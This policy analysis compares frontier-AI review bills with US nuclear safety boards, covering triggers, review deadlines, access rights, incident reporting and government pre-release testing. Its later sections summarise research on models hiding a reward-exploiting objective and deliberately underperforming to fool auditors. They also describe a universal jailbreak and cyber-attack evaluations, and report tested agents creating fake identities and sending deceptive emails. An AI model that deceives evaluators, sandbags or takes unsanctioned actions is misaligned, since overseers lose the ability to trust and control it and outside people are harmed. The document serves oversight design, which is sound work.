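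In its report, the Alliance asks Congress to drop the requirement that the committee review every construction permit, operating licence and renewal. The committee would review only issues that are both new and important for safety, and the Commission would direct the committee to those issues and set timelines. Applicants would no longer pay for the time NRC staff spend preparing for the committee.

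The Columbia figures make it hard to argue that the committee is a major cause of slow licensing, since abolishing its reviews would have saved a few months out of several years. But many of the Alliance's complaints are about preparation and cost, which the Columbia study could not measure. Interviews can't measure them either, although people who have attended dozens of meetings are probably right that some were unnecessary.

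Both reports agree that a repeat of an approved design rarely needs a full review, but they disagree about who should decide. Bowen and colleagues propose that Congress let the committee decline reviews, as the NRC suggested in 1975, and that the committee have the final say. They argue that commissioners have less technical breadth than the committee and would rely on advice from staff, who may not want their work examined. They also worry that a White House willing to fire commissioners could use the Commission's discretion to end the reviews. The executive order of May 2025 already calls for the committee to focus on "truly novel" issues but doesn't specify who decides what is novel.

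The committee's record supports trusting it with the choice. After eight licence renewals, it dropped the subcommittee meeting and shortened the full committee meeting, which cut the time applicants and staff had to spend by two-thirds. Repeat reviews also get shorter without any change in the law. Kairos Power applied for construction permits for two reactor projects of the same type, Hermes and Hermes 2. Subcommittee meetings took about 53 hours for the first and 19 for the second, and the time from the draft evaluation to the committee's letter fell from 3.1 months to 1.4.

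### What brings an AI model under review

AI developers don't have to apply for permission to train a model, so the bills cannot cover every application, as Section 182b does. They need a trigger, a test for which models or companies the law covers. The bills use training compute (the number of calculations that go into training a model), cost, tested capability, the developer's revenue, or some combination of these.

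Training compute is the most common test for which systems are reviewed. The Romney bill, S. 5616, covers a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and people in the United States can use it. The model must also be either broadly capable and general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity. S. 2938, from Hawley and Blumenthal, also uses training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so the reviewer could have months of warning. A compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with the same amount, which is why SB 1047 provided for yearly updates. Under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

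SB 1047 was also the main draft to use a cost threshold. Such a threshold spares universities and small companies, but it depends on accounting, because a developer has some freedom in how it divides the cost of chips, staff and failed experiments among its models.

Warner's July bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 5061, selects models by capability. It covers any model that shows "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health or safety, and any model that someone could modify to reach that level. This test comes closest to what worries legislators, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, and a developer would have to decide whether its model was covered before the government had seen it. The AI Risk Board is meant to settle which capabilities count, but it would have up to 120 days to hold its first meeting and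 no fixed deadline for an answer. The duty to hand over models has no such delay, so until the board decided, developers would have to interpret "high levels of performance" for themselves, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for those who withheld a covered model.

Revenue is the easiest trigger to check. A June 2026 House discussion draft, known as the Great American AI Act, put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But a revenue trigger would cover a rich company's harmless models and miss a dangerous one from a start-up that has not yet sold anything.

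The July version of the FRONTIER Act bases its requirements on training compute, revenue and AI development spending. As the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register and commission a yearly audit. This division is sensible because a small company can report on a model but may not be able to afford a compliance department.

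For a board that reviews models, though, money is the wrong trigger. A drafter could use compute to decide which developers must notify the board, and test results to decide which models get a full review. The compute threshold could then be low, because a developer that crossed it would have to do little more than notify the board and complete a short test.

### How long the reviewer gets

S. 5061 has the shortest window. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency's AI Security Center access to a model at least 21 days before release. This is a notice period. The draft does not require the agency to finish anything within it, and sets no deadline for the "voluntary security guidance" the agency would give developers. It also leaves open whether the 21 days start again if the developer changes the model during testing, as developers often will if the tests find a problem.

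The AI Safety Board bill reportedly has a 45-day window. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also mentions 45 and 90 days, but those are the periods for which emergency orders can restrict a model, not review periods, as the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains.

S. 5616 allows 90 days for a review. The developer would run an evaluation designed by the AI Safety Review Office and send in the results, and the office would judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. The 90 days begin when the office accepts the developer's notice, so an incomplete notice could add to the wait. If the office prohibited the model, the developer could ask for a second review, which could take another 90 days. The office may also choose not to review a model, a choice the ACRS does not have for new reactors.

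S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sets no time limit for review. It bars anyone from releasing an advanced system without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme and supplying the material the department requests. A developer could argue that it had complied as soon as it handed over the material, while the department could argue that a developer has not taken part until the tests are complete. A court would probably have to settle the dispute. The House draft from June avoids the problem because it requires no advance review. Developers would only have to publish a report before or at the same time as the release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

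A drafter also has to decide what happens if the reviewer is late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release, but developers may go ahead if it misses the deadline. Models could then be released unreviewed whenever CAISI was short of staff, and a government that disliked the law could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget. Section 182b has the opposite default, since it requires a report from the committee but sets no deadline. That protects the review, but under the same rule an understaffed AI board could delay a release indefinitely without finding a fault. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed deadline that the board could extend once by giving written reasons.

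### A developer that releases every two months

Suppose a developer releases a major model every two months and must wait for the full review each time. The table shows how much of the 61 days between releases each review window would take up, and the total review time in a year if the board reviews all six models or only two that it considers novel. The ACRS figure is the 2.5-month average for combined licences.

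| Review window | Share of the two-month cycle | Review days a year, six models | Review days a year, two novel models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days (S. 5061) | 34% | 126 | 42 |
| 45 days (AI Safety Board bill) | 74% | 270 | 90 |
| 76 days (ACRS average) | 125% | 456 | 152 |
| 90 days (S. 5616) | 148% | 540 | 180 |
| 180 days (S. 5616 with a second review) | 295% | 1,080 | 360 |

The ACRS takes up a small share of licensing time largely because licensing takes so long. Its review takes 2.5 months, which is 2.9 percent of a seven-year process but longer than this developer's whole two-month cycle. To keep an AI review within 3 to 11 percent of that cycle, the board would have to finish in about two to seven days.

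A developer could still release six models a year with a share above 100 percent, because reviews can overlap. Under the 90-day window, each model would reach the public three months after it was ready, and about a month after the developer had finished the next one. The developer's own staff could use the model throughout the review, because S. 5616 defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody.

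The board's main problem would be the number of reviews under way at once. Five developers at this pace would produce 30 models a year. The board would have three or four reviews open at any time with a 45-day window, and about seven with a 90-day window. In the four years that Bowen and colleagues looked at, the ACRS wrote between 22 and 30 reports a year, with 10 to 14 members and 23 to 33 full-time staff. Reviewing 30 models a year might therefore be manageable for a body of that size, but it would leave little time for anything else. The meeting schedule would also have to change, because if a board met ten times a year at even intervals, about four in ten of the 21-day windows would pass without a meeting.

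Limiting review to novel models would cut the work by two-thirds in this example, whichever window applied. But novelty is harder to define for AI models than for reactors. A second reactor built to an approved design has the same pumps and valves as the first, so the board can concentrate on the site. More training on the same AI model design can produce abilities that the previous version lacked and that the developer may not have predicted, so Gifford's 1962 warning about small changes applies fairly well to model updates. Even a modest change can also take time to review. When Westinghouse enlarged its approved AP600 reactor into the AP1000, the committee concentrated on the changes but still discussed the design at 19 meetings.

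The House draft from June would require a new report for any "substantial modification" of a model. If "substantial" is measured by the amount of new training, the rule could exempt a small update that makes a model much better at breaking into computer systems, for example. A test of what the model can do would be more reliable. The board could run a five-day screening test on all six models and spend a further 45 days only on each of the two whose results showed something new. That would take 120 days of review a year instead of 270, and four of the six models would wait less than a week.

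The developer should not decide whether a model is routine, since it gains the most from skipping the review. Kennedy's objection to leaving the choice with the regulator's staff applies here too. The safer arrangement is close to the one Olson described in 1962, in which the board hears about every release and chooses which ones to examine.

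## What the board may see

A board that is told about every release still has to find out what each model can do, and nearly all the evidence belongs to the developer. The law can entitle reviewers to documents on request, unfinished drafts, sworn testimony, incident reports, entry to sites, a permanent office on site, and access to the plant or model itself. The nuclear boards have most of these rights between them. The AI bills include some of them but often give them to an agency other than the board.

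### Rights of access in nuclear law

The DNFSB's rights are the widest. Its statute requires the Energy Department and its contractors to cooperate fully and to provide "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information that the board considers necessary. Most importantly, this wording lets the board decide what it needs. The board can also hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and documents, and set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary of Energy, even for classified information.

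According to GAO, the board sent the department 20 letters about safety issues in fiscal year 2024, and 10 of them required a report in return. One letter concerned a plutonium plant planned for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The designers had assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and get out before receiving any radiation. The board noticed that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and it required a written report and a briefing. The board had to read the design assumptions before the plant was built to catch this problem.

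The board also keeps resident inspectors at five of the ten active sites. They watch daily operations and report to the board every week, while engineers assigned to the other five sites report monthly. The board says that direct contact with operators and technical staff lets it catch problems early. It is not a neutral judge of its own work, but the claim is plausible because documents rarely record when workers skip a step.

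Congress created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board in 1987 for a narrower job, reviewing the Energy Department's scientific work on disposing of spent reactor fuel and other high-level waste. The board has an unusual right to see unfinished work. When it asks for information, the law requires the department to supply drafts and "documentation of work in progress" as well as finished reports. Reviewers can therefore object to a method before the department has based years of work on it.

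At civilian reactors, the NRC has the strongest rights of access. Its resident inspectors can go wherever the plant's regular employees can. Operators must report a declared emergency to the NRC within an hour and less urgent events within four or eight hours. A written report usually follows within 60 days. The ACRS has no inspectors or subpoena power and works mainly from the record that NRC staff compile.

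### The dispute over Order 140.1

The DNFSB's statute originally promised "ready access". In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which replaced a 2001 manual on how its staff should deal with the board. The order narrowed the board's access in four ways:

- It defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people beyond the site boundary, which left out the workers inside.
- It exempted facilities that the department judged unable to harm anyone off site.
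- It let officials withhold drafts and other records made before a decision.
- It dropped the old manual's clear commitment to give the board whatever the board considered necessary.

Under the first two rules, an accident that killed workers but released nothing beyond the site could have fallen outside the board's remit. The department would also have decided which of its own buildings the board could examine. Officials defended the order as an update that followed the statute and clarified who spoke for the department. Their argument about drafts had some merit, because staff may write less candidly if they expect an outsider to read every draft.

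The board argued in a September 2018 letter to Energy Secretary Rick Perry that the order conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act. It held three public hearings on the order between August 2018 and February 2019. Meanwhile, the department kept the board's staff out of some deliberations on the safety of nuclear explosive work at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads.

Congress largely sided with the board. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019, replaced "ready" access with "prompt and unfettered" access. It also extended access to facilities in every hazard category and wrote the safety of employees and contractors into the board's mission. To address the department's worry about candour, the act let the board read drafts and other deliberative material but barred it from publishing these or any other legally protected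 information.

The department issued a revised order, 140.1A, in 2020, and the two agencies then disagreed about what it meant. In October 2020 GAO found that they had not worked together effectively to clarify their roles. They later signed a memorandum of understanding, partly because the House Appropriations Committee had told them to. The memorandum covers access to facilities, personnel and information, and sets standards for communication. Both the revised order and the memorandum were in place when GAO reviewed the board in September 2025, and GAO considered its recommendations on the matter met.

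The board won, but the new statute took 19 months. A developer on a two-month release cycle would have released nine models in that time. An AI board in the same position would need a quicker remedy, such as a rule that a developer can't release a model while refusing a request for information.

### The same rights for an AI model

Most of these rights carry over to AI without much strain.

| Right | Nuclear example | Equivalent for a frontier model |
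|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | DNFSB reads design and safety documents | Training records, test results, security plans |
| Unfinished drafts | Waste board reads work in progress | Test results before the developer settles its public account |
| Entry to sites | DNFSB enters weapons facilities | Work on the developer's own secure machines |
| Resident inspectors | DNFSB at five sites; NRC at power plants | Evaluators based inside the company |
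| Hearings and subpoenas | DNFSB can compel testimony | Interviews with the staff who trained and tested the model |
| Incident reports | Reactor operators notify the NRC within hours | Reports of stolen weights or loss of control |
| The thing itself | Inspectors examine the plant | Queries, versions without safeguards, weights, models in internal use |

In the last row, "access to the model" can mean very different things. With the most basic access, an evaluator types questions and reads the answers, as a customer would. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and may run filters that block some answers. A refusal then shows that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but it is little evidence of what the model could do without them. To find that out, the evaluator needs a version with the safeguards switched off.

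A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. An evaluator who has them can also train the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears, or examine its internal activity while it answers. Training records show what the developer taught the model and what problems came up. The developer's staff can say which tests they ran but left out of the report.

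Drafters are most likely to miss internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company. A reactor does nothing before it starts up, but a developer can use a model for its own coding and research months before any customer sees it. In her office's release on the SAFE AI Act, Rep. Sara Jacobs justified the bill partly by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A right of access that begins shortly before public release may come too late for an accident of that kind.

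### What evaluators can conclude from each level of access

An evaluator without access to a model's weights can still prove through queries that the model is dangerous, for example by getting it to write a working attack on a power company's network. Failing to get a dangerous answer is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the evaluator may have asked badly, the safeguards may have blocked the answer, or the model may have performed below its ability.

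Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues compared audits with different levels of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study led by Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The study covered only one model and one team with query access alone. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more. It is still good evidence that a board with query access alone could miss something that a board with more access would find.

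With access to a model's weights, evaluators can also check whether a safeguard has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues studied methods for making models forget harmful knowledge. They could undo the best of these methods within 16 steps of further training. Evaluators who had only asked the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

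A board with more access can still reach a wrong answer. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their partners built five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could have. A second team could not reliably identify them. The deceptive models defeated methods based on querying them by imitating a weaker model. Examining the models' internals seemed more promising but also produced errors. Further training consistently brought out the hidden ability, sometimes from a single correct example, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement did not prove deception. This last problem is tolerable in a safety review because a board mostly needs to know how capable a model can become, rather than whether it was hiding the ability.

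In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Jacob Charnock and colleagues argue that limits on access to the model, information about it, and time for testing can each lead evaluators to miss a real danger. An evaluator who has the model's weights for only a weekend may learn less than one who has a month with a version that lacks safeguards.

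A board must also consider whether the company is telling the truth. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from short audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to continuous checks meant to withstand deliberate deception. A board should state in its report which kind of access it had, because a finding of "no dangerous capability" is of little use to readers unless they know whether the board could switch off the safeguards.

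### What the federal bills would open

The table compares the DNFSB's rights with those in the two U.S. Senate bills that describe access most fully. S. 2938 is from Hawley and Blumenthal, and S. 5061 is Warner's bill from July 2026.

| Provision | DNFSB statute | S. 2938 | S. 5061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives access | The board | Energy Department | NSA's AI Security Center |
| When | Whenever the board considers it necessary | On request, including during training | At least 21 days before release |
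| The thing itself | Facilities | Code, weights and the software that runs the model | Weights, configuration files, runtimes or software libraries |
| Records | Any information the board considers necessary | Training data; details of training and design | None listed |
| Staff | Access to personnel; subpoenas | None listed | None listed |
| Minimum fine for refusal | None | $1 million a day | $100,000 a day |

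S. 2938 is the stronger of the two on paper. It counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start training an advanced system, and developers must hand over materials whether or not they plan to release the model. The Energy Department could therefore ask about a model that existed only inside the company. The department may also request any materials the testing programme needs. The programme would try to break the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers are likely to use.

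The bill's definition of "deploy" includes giving anyone access to a system outside the developer's custody, with no exception for testing, so a developer that sent its model to a private evaluator before joining the programme might break the law. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) avoids this by excluding access that a developer gives a third party mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

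S. 5061 lists the weights, configuration files, runtimes and software libraries but joins them with "or", so a developer could argue that any one of them is enough. The bill requires "access" without stating whether the agency gets its own copy or must use the developer's machines. The duty begins with an upcoming release, so it would not apply to a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

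The House bills give much of the work to private assessors. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, required developers to give licensed verification organizations "sufficient access to company materials", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Unlike the DNFSB's statute, that phrase does not specify who decides what is sufficient. The assessor depends on the developer for its fee, so it may be reluctant to prolong a dispute over access.

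The July FRONTIER Act goes further than S. 5061 on internal use. It would require a large developer's published safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. An assessor could check that explanation, but the requirement would not by itself give anyone access to the internal model.

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of her November revision on the 19th, with the full text to follow. The revision still relies on verification organizations, so its access guarantee should let the assessor decide what it needs and should explicitly cover access to model weights, versions without safeguards, and staff. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, which is closer to the DNFSB's use of resident inspectors and would make it harder for a developer to control what reviewers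 hear.

### An adviser without the evidence

Warner's bill sends models to the NSA's AI Security Center but sends the AI Risk Board only threat information. It does not give the board any models, the Center's test results, or the right to ask for a particular test.

There are decent reasons to keep the weights from the board. It would include part-time members and employees of rival developers, and every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. The NSA, by contrast, has secure facilities and staff who work with classified systems every day.

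The ACRS shows that an adviser can do its job without running the tests, as long as it can read the staff's draft evaluation and question its authors. The AI Risk Board would have no such evaluation to read. It would have to define dangerous performance from published research, threat briefings and whatever its industry members chose to share, and it could not tell whether the Center had tested a model properly.

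The Center's priorities might not match the board's either. The bill directs the Center's guidance at threats to the models and at foreign actors who might use them for hacking, weapons or surveillance. The board's remit covers any serious risk to public health or safety, including harm a model causes with no foreign actor involved. The board might not learn of such a risk if the Center never tested for it.

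The NSA's appointee to the board might pass on what the Center had learned, but a board should not depend on one member choosing to share it. The bill might also give the board indirect access to a secure test-bed, a closed computing environment for trying out models. The NSA would run the test-bed and would have to make it available to other federal agencies that cover the cost. The board sits inside NIST, so NIST could perhaps pay for the board's access. Infrastructure operators and outside researchers would have a clearer route to the test-bed than the board would.

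A short amendment would fix most of this. The weights could stay where they are, but the Center would send the board its test plans and results, including drafts. The board could request further tests, and the Center would have to explain any refusal in writing.

### Incident reports

Incident reports show what a model did outside testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI as saying that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough." He urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harmful events. S. 2938 has no such system. It defines an "adverse AI incident", which according to Legisletter includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and a model hiding its true capabilities. But the bill uses the term to decide what to test for, and developers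 would not have to report such incidents.

The FRONTIER Act has a firmer duty. Its authors cut the deadline from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in July, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk
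- loss of control of the model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the second requires any harm, so the government could learn from near misses. The fourth excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This spares developers from filing a report each time such a test does so, but a board would want those results too and should be able to request them separately.

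Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a standalone bill on incident reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days after discovering certain dangerous incidents to notify the Commerce Department. For the most serious threats, the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress, as PYMNTS reported. The bill also covers dangerous capabilities and security breaches, according to the Office of Congressman Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The requirement to tell Congress is worth copying because the department could not keep the most serious threats to itself.

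Reporting under Warner's bill would be voluntary. NIST would have a year to set up a system for companies, researchers and others to report incidents, and a public database with the names removed. The bill defines an incident broadly, as any event that materially increases certain risks. Voluntary reporting can work well for small errors that people are willing to admit, but it is much less likely to produce a prompt report of something that could drive away a developer's biggest customers.

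Even 72 hours is slow by reactor standards, but a reactor operator usually knows at once that a pump has failed, while a developer may need days to work out why a model behaved strangely. The NRC deals with this in two stages, asking for a quick notice first and an explanation later. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) explains that the July FRONTIER Act would let people amend their reports, so it could work in a similar way. Under all these bills, the reports go to the Commerce Department or NIST, so a standing board would need its own right to receive them, on the same day and without redactions.

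Staff are another source of early warning. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does include a confidential channel for safety incidents, but it would be less useful to an employee who knew that the company had quietly skipped a test than to one who saw a model escape its controls.

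### Trade secrets, stolen weights and classified material

Developers can reasonably worry that what they show a reviewer will reach a competitor. Training methods are among their most valuable secrets, and a public records request could expose a careless agency's files. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports and their supporting material from such requests. According to PolicyRisk, developers could keep sensitive material confidential but would still have to give the regulator unredacted copies. Congress made much the same arrangement for the DNFSB in 2019, giving reviewers full access but limiting what they publish.

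The Federation of American Scientists, in its proposal for a voluntary hub for AI incident reports, argued that many federal agencies can already handle sensitive data such as the specifications of AI systems. That is probably true of documents, but weights are a harder case because someone who steals them has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. Under S. 5061, the NSA might end up holding the weights of every leading American model, which would make it an extraordinary target for theft.

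It is safer for reviewers to go to the model. The DNFSB sends inspectors to Los Alamos rather than having plutonium shipped to Washington. Similarly, evaluators could work on the developer's machines, in a locked room if necessary, and take away only their results. The developer could then watch their tests, so the law would have to forbid it from using them to train the model. A government test-bed suits the most sensitive tests, which the developer should not see. Warner's bill would need an update on this point, because it directs the NSA to draw on resources from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

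When material is classified, the government holds the secrets instead of the developer. A serious test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may require questions and answers that the developer's staff cannot lawfully see. S. 2938 would provide classified testing in the Energy Department, which already has that knowledge. S. 5061 requires board members to hold Top Secret clearances, but nuclear weapons data has its own access rules, so the board might need further authorization to see it.

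The clearance clause also gives the Commerce Secretary a way to shape the board. Within 60 days of a member's appointment, the Secretary must decide whether to restrict their access to classified information, and a restricted member loses the seat. The bill lists no grounds for the decision and provides no appeal. A later draft should leave the decision to the officials who normally grant clearances, and let members without a clearance keep working on unclassified matters.

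## Testing before release by government institutes

Two government institutes, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, already test frontier models before public release, though neither has a legal right to demand access to a model. Both run their own tests, so their work is closer to that of the NRC's technical staff than that of the ACRS. An AI board would probably depend on one of these institutes for much of its evidence.

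### The two institutes

CAISI is part of NIST. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order of October 2023, and Congress has never passed a law establishing it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute remained. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". Its new mission gave more weight to national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to voluntary standards, and to how American AI compares with foreign systems.

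The institute started small, with Congress setting aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. Its leadership has been unsteady. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chris Fall left in July 2026 after three months as director, and that the head of NIST took over temporarily.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. It grew out of a government taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It was called the AI Safety Institute until ministers renamed it in February 2025.

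### What a developer agrees to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some tests can take place in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

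The findings go back to the developer to support "voluntary product improvements". The announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no duty to fix the problems CAISI finds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

AISI tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It also studies whether a model might work against the people using it. AISI worked with Anthropic to test pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage AI safety research. The tests simulated a model working inside an AI company, so they are relevant to internal deployment, which most of the bills barely cover.

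### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's cybersecurity evaluation of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is among the best documented of these pre-release tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test.

The first consisted of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

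The second test was closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It was the first model to finish, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on another network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. It got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so the result shows little about its skill with industrial equipment.

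AISI's test networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Performance was still rising when the model reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better.

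By a standard statistical estimate, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. The result shows that the model can do the task, which is what a safety reviewer most needs to know, but ten attempts are too few to rank it precisely against another model.

The result also went out of date quickly. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be chance, but the success on "Cooling Tower" was new. A board that relied on the April report would have been wrong about "Cooling Tower" a month later.

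Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, including big technology companies and banks, and had added another 150 organisations by early June. Anthropic had its own evidence of the model's hacking ability, so it is hard to tell how much AISI's test affected the decision to limit access.

### GPT-5.5 and its safeguards

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI looked for a way around the safeguards meant for public users of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, AISI's researchers developed a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's refusals. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including tasks where the model acts over many steps.

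OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final set worked because of a configuration problem in the version it had. This is a weak point in voluntary testing, because fixes also need to be checked and nothing obliged OpenAI to supply a working version and wait for a second test.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did about equally well in AISI's attack tests, but GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview. Anthropic's caution therefore provided limited protection, since attackers could try GPT-5.5 instead.

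CAISI also took part. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, has a section on CAISI's evaluation of the model's biological capabilities. System cards are one of the main ways the public learns that a government test took place, but the developer writes them.

### When a test goes wrong

Government testers can also cause the harm they are looking for. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing in a routine cybersecurity exercise acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

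The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. OpenAI said the connection let agents find their own tools, as a real attacker would.

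AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account. By 1 October, it had changed the security of its evaluations and described the work still to do. This was a good response, but AISI investigated itself, much as the Energy Department judged its own nuclear safety before the DNFSB existed. A standing board could review how the institute contains its tests as well as what it finds.

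### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model. Trump postponed signing it after industry objected, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified set of tests for how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework with three parts:

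1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences before wider release.

The order covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was unusually good at designing a pathogen but mediocre at hacking. The order does not mention CAISI, which already had the agreements and experience. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order states that nothing in its section on model release authorises a mandatory licence or clearance.

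The law firm briefing *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up extensive procedures, including the classified tests and the review window. A later administration could use much of this for compulsory review, but it would need the legal authority to require it.

The Congressional Research Service saw three ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short. It also noted that the order provides no new money. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Don Beyer, later a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, criticised it for still leaving companies free to release powerful models.

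### What happened to that summer's models

The framework was not ready until 1 August, so the most important releases of June and July went through improvised reviews instead.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department did not disclose its concern at first, and officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide within hours. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Lau and colleagues report that Fall, then CAISI's director, joined the talks on restoring access. Involving the head of the testing institute in negotiations over a penalty may make developers less willing to show CAISI their problems.

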